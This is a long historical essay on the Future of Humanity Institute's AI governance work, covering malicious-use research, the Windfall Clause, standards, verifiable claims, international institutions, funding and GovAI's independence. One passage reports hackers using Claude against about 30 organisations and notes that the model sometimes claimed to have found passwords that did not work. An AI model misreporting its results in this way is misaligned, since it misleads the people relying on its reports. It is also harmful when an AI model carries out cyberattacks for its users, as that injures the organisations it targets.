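The plan for an Atomic Development Authority was detailed, but governments still didn't agree to it. FHI researchers faced a similar difficulty when they began to design rules for AI. They could work out whether a scheme was consistent, whether existing law allowed it and what incentives it would create, but this analysis couldn't show whether a company or government would adopt the scheme, or keep to it once it became expensive.

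### Malicious use

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) combined the workshop's findings with later research by its 26 authors. Seven of them were at FHI, including Miles Brundage, Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel. Four came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and three from OpenAI. The rest worked at other universities, a security company, think tanks and non-profits.

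"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered only deliberate attacks, using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

Much of the argument is about the cost of labour. A criminal who sends the same phishing email to a million people can expect very few to fall for it. A message tailored to one person works better, but somebody skilled has to research the victim and write it. If software can do both jobs, the criminal can send tailored messages in bulk, and people who were once too unimportant to target become worth attacking. The same reasoning applies to any attack that a shortage of skilled people now limits. AI can also put distance between attackers and victims, which may make some people more willing to attack.

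"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the threats with short stories. In the digital security story, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains. She manages a company's security robot, and she opens a train set brochure that contains malware. In the physical security story, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb slips into a ministry and sweeps the corridors like the other robots. When it recognises the finance minister, it approaches her and the bomb explodes. In the political story, police arrest a man at work because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his purchases, which include smoke bombs for a protest. The paper also predicted fake videos of politicians and propaganda written for individual voters.

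The four main recommendations in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" were modest. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they study, and should contact the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use. They should also adopt good practice from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. Finally, a wider range of people should join the discussion.

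Brundage and colleagues also looked for points where attacks could be blocked without monitoring everyone, which Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would require. One company, DJI, made about 70% of the world's consumer drones, so a regulator could demand safeguards from a few manufacturers. Governments already restricted ingredients for explosives. These measures would miss some attackers, but most of the attacks were far less destructive than a homemade nuclear bomb, so stopping most of them would still be worthwhile.

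Another suggestion was central access, in which people use an AI system over the internet without getting a copy of it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020 and cited the ability to respond to misuse as one reason.

In 2018 "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by security researchers. By 2025 there were several. In May the FBI warned that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials. In November the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

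Both cases fit the argument about labour. They are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because the five-year forecast period ended in 2023 and the authors gave no probabilities. They also said that some of their scenarios might never happen, and the robot assassin has no well-known counterpart. The hacking case gives some support to central access, since Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts, which it couldn't have done if they had been running their own copy of a model.

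### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had made universal benefit one of their policy aims, but sharing AI's profits fairly requires a mechanism. Bostrom's 2005 note had suggested that a singleton could share the gains from a breakthrough more equally. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a contract instead. Before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, an AI company would promise to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues published a longer report with the same title in January 2020.

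All six authors gave FHI's governance centre as their affiliation. Cullen O'Keefe was also a policy researcher at OpenAI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*. OpenAI might one day have had to sign the clause.

O'Keefe and his co-authors define a windfall as profit that a firm couldn't earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit, but it measures profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

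| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away a little under 10% of its profit. It would keep at least half of any extra dollar it earned, so it would still have a reason to grow.

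The schedule matches the definition only roughly. In 2017, when the world economy was worth $81 trillion, payments would have begun at an annual profit of $81 billion, which a very successful oil company might reach without AI. The 1% rate is deliberately low because O'Keefe and his co-authors want companies to make small payments as they approach a windfall, partly to test whether the clause works before large sums depend on it.

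They also estimate what the promise would cost a company in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that the company reaches the profits in the example and then pays $488.12 billion a year forever. After discounting, the expected cost is about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in comparable dollars. The stated discount rate is 10% a year, but at exactly 10% the cost would be about $1 billion, so they probably used an unrounded rate closer to 11%. The clause looks affordable either way, because the estimate is today's value of all future payments, while Gilead's donation covered only one year. The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumed 1% chance of success, since a company that put its chance at 10% would face an expected cost ten times as high.

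The legal argument also rests on this low expected cost. Managers of American companies must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion and have accepted charitable gifts on the ground that giving benefits the donor. Courts judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. O'Keefe and his co-authors compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a small company, but the options were reasonable when issued. A donation benefits shareholders less directly than options do, because it goes to strangers rather than to the person who has to make the company succeed. The argument also gets weaker as a windfall gets closer, so a company that wanted to sign would have the best legal case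 for doing so early.

Some people would prefer governments to tax the profits. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that taxation might be better overall, and the clause could require less from a company that also pays high taxes. But they argue that persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and that a tax usually benefits only the country that collects it. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach and mentions a concern that taxes may not be enough if major AI laboratories monopolise windfall profits. However, voters can remove a government that spends badly, while the 2019 paper does not settle who would distribute the windfall or to whom they would answer.

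The clause might also discourage investment. O'Keefe wrote about the proposal in *FHI Report*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, where a reader called Larks commented with the example of a project with a 20% return. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, both calculated on the full profit, investors would keep only 5%, and they would probably put their money elsewhere. However, the 50% rate applies only to profit above a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, investors in the same project would keep 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

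Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed, so the most public-spirited developers could lose the race. One way to prevent this is to exempt new investors' shares from the clause. Larks pointed out that a start-up could then sell so many new shares that the clause covered only 1% of the company. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably for the company to issue a special class of shares to a trust when it signed, while the shares were worth little.

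A company could also break its promise. O'Keefe and his co-authors think careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some evasion, but admit that the clause probably can't deal with a firm determined to ignore the law. A later series of posts, *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, examines whether courts would enforce such a promise. In countries with English-style common law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and a company that signs the clause may receive nothing. Another post in the series, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that satisfactory remedies are lacking if a developer breaks the agreement. The writer planned to cover seven legal systems but put the project aside, unfinished, in 2023.

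Even a perfectly drafted Windfall Clause, which would commit an AI firm in advance to share extremely large profits, needs a court that can enforce it. A court could plausibly do so against a firm that earns 2% of world output. But a firm with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the ruling, so the clause offers the least protection in the case that worried Bostrom most.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a formal model of AI competition. Sharing the winnings makes losing less bad, much as lower enmity does in the race models. In the model, firms benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous.

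No leading AI company was publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause by the end of 2025. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which from 2019 limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. That stake could still be worth an enormous amount, so benefit sharing didn't end, but the change shows that a company may rewrite such a promise once large profits look likely. The unfinished legal work matters because a Windfall Clause would be harder to rewrite if outsiders could take the company to court.

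### Standards

A company could honour a Windfall Clause and still build AI recklessly. Technical standards address AI development more directly. Peter Cihon, a research affiliate of FHI's governance centre, wrote about them with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues that existing bodies could spread safety rules around the world without a new authority. Cihon considers the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) the two most important.

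A standard can set requirements for a product, such as that a system fail safely, or for a process, such as how a laboratory should check for dangers during research. Standards are formally voluntary, but a government may write one into law or buy only from suppliers that meet it, and large customers may also demand it. Cihon reports that international bodies have spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries in this way.

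Cihon also thinks standards could help rivals trust each other. A laboratory that publicly commits to a safety standard tells competitors something about its work without revealing how its systems operate. Agreement on definitions and measurements can also lead to stricter rules later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. One objection is that standards make an industry more efficient, so they could speed up AI development and intensify the race. Cihon replies that standards bodies will do this work whether or not people worried about safety take part, and that if those people stay away, the industry will get the efficiency without the safety rules.

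Cihon's main reservation is about fundamental research. A hospital can insist that a diagnostic system meet a standard before buying it, but a laboratory's early experiments have no customer to do the same. This is a serious gap because the greatest dangers might arise in those experiments. Cihon also found that the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from standards work. He advised them to hire people who understood it, and urged AI researchers to join standards committees or draft their own standards and hand them over later.

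Five years on, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still used Cihon's description of international efforts as mainly about market efficiency and ethics. There had been some progress by then, as ISO and the IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Certification shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

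The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards to explain what companies must do, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. Existing bodies may work faster than a new world authority would, but they can still fall behind the technology.

### Claims that outsiders can check

A standard also does little good if nobody can tell whether a company follows it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on inspections, laws and technical checks rather than on a manufacturer's claim to care about safety. AI companies had published many ethical principles by 2020, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies acted on them.

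The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and has 59 authors. Only five listed FHI as an affiliation: Dafoe, Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung, Carina Prunkl and Brian Tse. Ten listed OpenAI, including Brundage, who had moved there from FHI. Flynn had also left FHI, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the five lead authors was at FHI, so the report is more the work of a wider network than of the institute.

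By a verifiable claim, the authors mean a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence. They don't expect mathematical certainty. Their ten recommendations concern three parts of AI development:

- **Institutions:** A task force should study how to organise and pay for audits by third parties. Developers should run red team exercises, in which people try to misuse or break a system, offer rewards to anyone who finds bias or safety problems, and share information about incidents.
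- **Software:** Safety-critical systems should keep audit trails, which are records that help investigators trace the cause of an accident. Developers and funders should support research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and developers should use techniques that protect personal data.
- **Hardware:** Chips for AI should have security features that help back up claims about privacy. At least one laboratory should measure in great detail how much computing power a project uses, and governments should pay for computing power so that academics can test companies' claims.

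Some of these measures could make a race safer. A developer may cut corners because it suspects that its rivals are doing so, and one of the report's guiding questions is whether the developer can check that they aren't. Dafoe had rated AI poorly on how easily parties could verify compliance, and these measures were an attempt to make verification easier.

The race models also give a reason to be careful about what to verify. Evidence that a rival tests its systems properly should reassure a developer, but learning that the rival is using twice as much computing power might alarm it. In the 2013 model, teams that can see one another's capabilities often take fewer precautions. Measuring computing power precisely could therefore help a treaty inspector but also make an unregulated race worse.

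Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify every important claim and that someone must still give developers a reason to behave well. For example, an audit that finds a serious fault achieves little if the company can ignore it.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. This showed that direct competitors could cooperate on testing, but the tests were voluntary and covered only publicly available models. A government checking whether a secret project was safe would need access to unreleased systems and the power to demand it.

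### One international body or several

Somebody would also have to decide which audits and standards applied across borders. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The G7 failed to agree on it in 2019 after the United States opposed it, and the talks moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international bodies to ask whether AI needed a central institution. Cihon and Matthijs Maas were affiliated with FHI's governance centre, and Maas was also at the University of Copenhagen. Luke Kemp, who later wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, was at Cambridge.

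Cihon and his co-authors treat centralisation as a matter of degree and assume that some fragmentation will remain in a world without a global government. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Even the WTO is nothing like a singleton, and it resembles one of the weaker third-party bodies in Dafoe's agenda.

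The first argument for a single body is political power. The WTO, for example, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. The second argument is that separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer by encouraging the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on a correction.

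A single body is also more efficient than several. Poorer countries and campaign groups can't afford to send people to every organisation's meetings, and the organisations would have to compete for the same few machine learning experts.

But a central body takes a long time to create. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Talks on new technologies tend to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

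A single world body for AI may be brittle once it exists. A company that wants to influence the rules needs to lobby only one institution, and an institution with a fixed mission may not adapt when the technology changes. If a prominent body failed, governments might also be less willing to try again. A system of several bodies would fail completely only if all of them failed at once. Powerful countries can still dominate such a system, since they can afford to send lobbyists to every body.

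There is also a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they promise. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. A central body for AI would probably face the same choice, because the states that lead in AI are among the least willing to accept global rules. Smaller agreements on particular uses might attract these states more easily.

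Separate bodies also allow forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution suits it best. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to get a ban when the existing forum was too slow, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Forum shopping also partly answers Bostrom's warning about a bad singleton. States can correct a badly run institution by leaving it or starting a rival, which nobody could do under a world authority.

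Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted researchers to monitor whether the various bodies contradicted one another, whether they coordinated, and whether anyone was dealing with neglected problems such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare.

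Their historical examples show that each advantage and drawback is possible, but not how common it is. They also admit that structure may not be the real problem. The WTO's success, for example, may owe as much to strong American support as to its design. If the leading states don't want rules for AI, moving the negotiations into a single institution won't persuade them.

The forecast of continued fragmentation was right for at least the next five years. The proposal from Canada and France became the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, with the United States as a founding member, but it could only advise. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but neither could make binding rules. The EU asked for more with its AI Act, and in July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose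 models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

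## Organisational records: funding, the 2021 spin-out and what followed

The Windfall Clause and the papers on standards and world institutions came from a research group that was a few years old and depended on donors. FHI was a small institute in a philosophy faculty, and it needed money and new kinds of staff before it could study Chinese industrial policy or the history of arms control. Grant records, announcements and interviews show fairly clearly who paid and who joined. They are less reliable about why the research changed, because most of them come from people who ran the programme, funded it or wanted it to continue.

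### Money and people, 2015 to 2018

The main sums Sandberg lists for FHI between 2005 and 2016 total about £4.4 million. Roughly 60% came from what is now the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary part of the university. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave about 20% for research on whether insurers relying on the same disaster models might all make the same mistake. Sandberg admits that in the early years researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics just to pay the bills.

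In 2015 Elon Musk funded a $10 million grant programme on AI risk at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The programme invited bids for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, added $1,186,000. About 300 applicants competed for nearly $7 million. The largest grant, £1 million, went to FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for a joint centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

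This became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, dates the centre to 2015 and gives the grant as $1.5 million, while Sandberg says it started in 2016. Its early work mixed old questions with new methods. Kumar says Bostrom's paper on openness covered "singleton versus multipolar scenarios", where multipolar means several independent powers remain. The philosopher Toby Ord drafted a comparison between AI and the development of the atomic bomb. Participants at a May 2016 workshop discussed whether countries could build advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station.

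Kumar also mentions that Carrick Flynn was helping Allan Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained how he came to the subject (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). He had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate, but became a scholar of war and peace and planned to return to AI once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat people at Go. When AlphaGo showed in 2016 that they could, he contacted Bostrom.

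Open Philanthropy then gave Yale two gifts totalling $299,320, which covered two full-time research assistants and part of the cost of Dafoe's salary and move to Oxford. It later gave Oxford £323,646 to continue the work at FHI.

*AI*, the University of Oxford's case study of the research's influence, dates Dafoe's employment at the university only from 4 September 2018. This is consistent with his arrival at FHI in 2017, because he was still at Yale then.

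GovAI's founding in 2018 seems to have been mainly a change of name. Dafoe says in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the group started calling itself a centre partly to signal its growth. It had five full-time researchers, the equivalent of one and a half project managers, and a network of affiliates. In the interview published that May, he had spoken of "almost a dozen" people, which probably included some affiliates.

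The table lists the main documented grants that paid for the programme or for the institutions around it.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through the Future of Life Institute | FHI and its Cambridge counterpart | £1 million | Joint centre on AI policy |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million | Effects of machine intelligence |
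| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on global politics |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million | General support, including part of the governance programme |
| About 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford | £323,646 | Dafoe's work at FHI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | FHI | Up to £13.3 million | AI safety and governance, biosecurity, training |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support |

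The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) explains that FHI had to share the Leverhulme money with several universities, and that the centre the money paid for was at Cambridge. GovAI also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and worked with Baobao Zhang, lead author of the American opinion survey, on a separate $250,000 grant.

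The 2018 award was by far the largest, worth about three times the total Sandberg lists for the institute's first decade, and was the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But only £6 million was committed up front, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy, which puts the maximum at £13,428,434 over three years, made part of the award conditional on successful hiring. The money also had to support biosecurity research, a training programme for young researchers and up to eight graduate students. Sandberg says FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped hiring altogether. The governance researchers therefore received far less than the headline figure.

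### Why the research became more empirical

In 2017 much of the work on AI strategy was still closer to philosophy than to social science. Flynn called this work "disentanglement". A researcher would start with a large and confused question, such as whether one AI project would be safer than many, and try to separate it into parts that other people could study. Flynn considered Bostrom outstanding at this, but thought that few people could do it and that it was hard to tell in advance who could.

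Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that disentanglement seemed the highest priority but was difficult to do at scale. He also thought researchers had found enough clear questions for "normal science" to begin. Specialists in diplomatic history, international relations, forecasting or the design of institutions could each take one of these questions and use the methods they already knew.

This suggests a practical reason for the change. Once FHI had money to hire dozens of people, there weren't enough philosophers like Bostrom to fill the posts, but it could hire historians and survey researchers.

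There was also an intellectual case for doing more empirical work. People who reason about governments and companies from outside may draw neat distinctions that anyone who had worked in one would quickly reject. If so, a case study can show that a philosopher asked the wrong question, as well as answer one that a philosopher has already clarified.

Hiring political scientists probably shaped the institute's methods more than anything else. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted his first recruits to have "brainpower" and to be willing to work in areas with no clear methodology. By 2017 the institute was looking for people who knew about Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting or survey data. Case studies, surveys and formal models are ordinary tools in political science, Dafoe's discipline, and he co-wrote the surveys of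 AI researchers and the American public as well as the study of the Baruch Plan.

But FHI's philosophers had used some of these tools before he arrived. Sandberg and Bostrom ran a survey on machine intelligence in 2011, Bostrom later ran another with Vincent Müller, and the race model dates from 2013. Ord's draft on the atomic bomb was ready by April 2016, before Oxford had a governance programme. Political scientists later expanded this work and brought more skill to it.

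Dafoe said the question should guide his colleagues' research. He compared choosing projects that suit one's methods to looking for lost keys under a street lamp instead of where they fell. He expected some political scientists to find AI an awkward subject because it is hard to run experiments on the future.

Funders' priorities help explain why the programme grew. In the 2015 call for proposals, funders asked for policy centres before FHI had a governance team, and Open Philanthropy intended part of its 2018 award to keep and attract governance researchers. It's harder to show that donors wanted surveys or historical cases in particular, because most of the money was for a person, a subject or the institute in general. Sandberg says Open Philanthropy's support left FHI free to expand however it thought would make the most difference. One small exception is a $30,000 grant from Open Philanthropy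 for a survey of economists.

FHI also influenced its donors. Open Philanthropy told the University of Oxford that FHI had been an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner" and that Bostrom's work had directly informed its decisions. Open Philanthropy's chief executive said *Superintelligence* had helped persuade him to take AI risk seriously. Bostrom had therefore helped to set the priorities of the donor that later funded his institute's growth.

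Demand from governments and companies is the weakest explanation for the original change, though both were interested in the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The Lords committee later recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI, and said that researchers applying for grants should have to show they understood how others might misuse their work. Bostrom also spoke at DeepMind and the Bank of England.

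The University of Oxford's case study presents these events as effects of FHI's research. British universities submitted such case studies to a national assessment that affects their public funding, so Oxford had a strong reason to make the connections look close. Some of the connections are weak. For example, a parliamentary group cited Dafoe's remark that AI is both a national and an international issue, then recommended looking at it through "both a national and international lens", a conclusion it could easily have reached without him.

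The governance team also had little to offer policymakers at that stage. Jade Leung, then one of its researchers, told Kumar that its near-term recommendations weren't yet robust and concrete enough. Flynn thought most policy work should wait, because it is hard to reverse a law after lobbying for it. Demand from governments better explains the later shift towards concrete advice. GovAI said in 2021 that most of its policy work had been fairly foundational, but that in the previous year or two more of it had been concrete advice, because governments were trying to regulate AI.

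Progress in AI affected all of this. AlphaGo led Dafoe to Bostrom, and probably also made it easier for donors and members of parliament to take the subject seriously. But because a famous Go match makes a better story than several years of grant applications, participants may exaggerate such turning points in hindsight.

### Leaving Oxford

GovAI announced on a forum for effective altruists that it was becoming an independent non-profit. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role. The university said he couldn't hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his holding both.

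This is compatible with Sandberg's view that GovAI left to escape bureaucracy. GovAI said it had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would have much less administration and could do more kinds of work. Most of its members were also based at other universities, companies and think tanks by then. The announcement is the better evidence of what triggered the decision, since the people who made the decision wrote the announcement at the time. But several researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, so its leaders had reason to be polite about Oxford.

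Dafoe's new job at DeepMind immediately raised concern because DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. A forum reader asked how GovAI could study such regulation impartially if one of its leaders worked at DeepMind, and quoted the 2018 agenda's questions about when a state might take control of AI companies. GovAI replied that it would try to avoid a board with a majority from industry, policy or academia, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions. It also said its work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

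That last point was only partly reassuring, because a research centre can protect a company's interests by choosing safe topics as well as by reaching convenient conclusions. Keeping someone out of particular decisions does little to prevent that. GovAI said on its website that it didn't take money from private companies. The same reader wanted a permanent rule, because even the hope of a future donation might influence what researchers wrote.

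Dafoe had originally planned to stay on as a co-leader, but by the time GovAI announced its relaunch he had become president, advising the organisation and collaborating on research. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, led GovAI as acting director. This arrangement reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because Dafoe was also on the advisory board. Two other board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were directors of OpenAI at the time.

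GovAI said its mission would still be to help humanity "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", and that its research would change little. The main change was that it would do more to train people and build up the field, through fellowships, a conference, student prizes and possibly more policy advice. It planned to experiment for about two years and drop activities that didn't seem to work.

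GovAI had 18 affiliates and a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, with an eleventh member about to join. The team kept its mix of methods after the move. Noemi Dreksler ran surveys, Anton Korinek led work on economics, and Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford, who co-wrote the later race models, worked on strategic modelling. GovAI's money came from Open Philanthropy and two other philanthropic funders. It stayed in the same building as FHI, so in its first months independence changed its legal position more than its day-to-day operations.

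### The end of FHI

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Sandberg says that in 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. Lead researchers and most of the promising junior staff eventually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. The freeze may not have been complete, because Open Philanthropy's list of grants to FHI includes about $3.1 million for research scholars, labelled 2021.

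Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, read and written, after the funder and the university had both approved it. One administrator made that amount of work a unit and called it "the Oxford". Sandberg also says the faculty made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, which was a serious obstacle for an institute whose largest team studied politics.

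Oxford gave a much shorter explanation in a statement to the press. It said that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research and had decided after such a review to close FHI. It didn't say what the faculty thought was wrong.

The detailed account comes almost entirely from one side, and press reports such as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* relied on it. The account is more believable because Sandberg also criticises FHI. He says the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other departments. It also kept an informal structure after growing too large for one. FHI's employment practices also made it fragile. It preferred contracts of two or three years so that it could let people go if they didn't fit, and extended only about 30% of them. A hiring freeze would empty such an institute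 much faster than a department with permanent staff.

The dispute with the faculty was an ordinary coordination problem. FHI wanted to move quickly, while the faculty had rules that applied to everyone and little reason to make exceptions. Sandberg concludes that an institute inside a larger organisation has to make sure both sides' incentives match and that both sides can see this.

### GovAI's work since independence

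GovAI now concentrates on security threats from general-purpose AI systems. Its research covers responsible development, regulation, the control of computing power and international governance. The last of these deals with international coordination, the problem that led Bostrom to the idea of a singleton.

Two studies show the new emphasis. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, led *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), with co-authors who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that the most capable AI models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and those abilities can spread quickly to other people. It proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report certain work, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. An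 ordinary national government could do all of this. The company employees brought technical knowledge to the paper, but their involvement also gave firms a chance to shape rules that could burden smaller competitors more than themselves.

Several GovAI researchers also worked on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, governments can count chips and deny people access to them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government could therefore use chips to find out who is training powerful models, direct resources towards useful projects, or enforce rules. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report focused on uranium mines for similar reasons, but controlling chips doesn't require one authority to own everything.

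The paper warns that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. They could also become less effective if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Neither paper tests its proposals on evidence from an existing scheme, so both are closer to the earlier work on institutional design than to the surveys or historical cases.

GovAI's influence on people is easier to document than its influence on policy. It says its alumni have gone to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, to government and to think tanks. Among those who left for a think tank was Flynn, GovAI's founding assistant director according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. GovAI also says its research on "cooperative AI" led to the creation of a $15 million charitable foundation.

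These careers partly support Dafoe's claim that most of the value of governance research lies in expertise and connections rather than written answers. But a list of employers doesn't show what anyone achieved there. The training was a success if former GovAI researchers make companies more careful, but if the companies mainly gain credibility from hiring them, the training may have helped the firms it was supposed to help govern.

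Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has remained an important donor. It gave GovAI almost $3 million for general support in February 2025, following a grant in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. GovAI no longer depends on a university faculty, but it still relies on a funder that has supported this research since it began at Yale.

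### Where the older questions went

Bostrom continued to work on how the world should control very powerful AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper, he proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under rules set by their host government, and that investors worldwide be able to buy shares in these companies. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He compares this model with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN, and an international consortium like Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites.

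Wide share ownership would spread the profits, as the Windfall Clause was meant to, and would give foreigners a reason to want the leading company to succeed. It would also need fewer new institutions than a world authority would. Its main weakness is that foreign shareholders would depend on the host government's courts and police to enforce their legal claim on the company. If that government thought AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, it might value that advantage more than its reputation with investors.

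In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading efforts. Merging would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the one with China. A single project might be easier to keep secret, but it would also be a more attractive target. The paper tentatively opposes merging, mainly because it could concentrate too much power. In the 2013 race model, fewer teams often meant less danger, but that model could not represent what the winner might do to everyone else.

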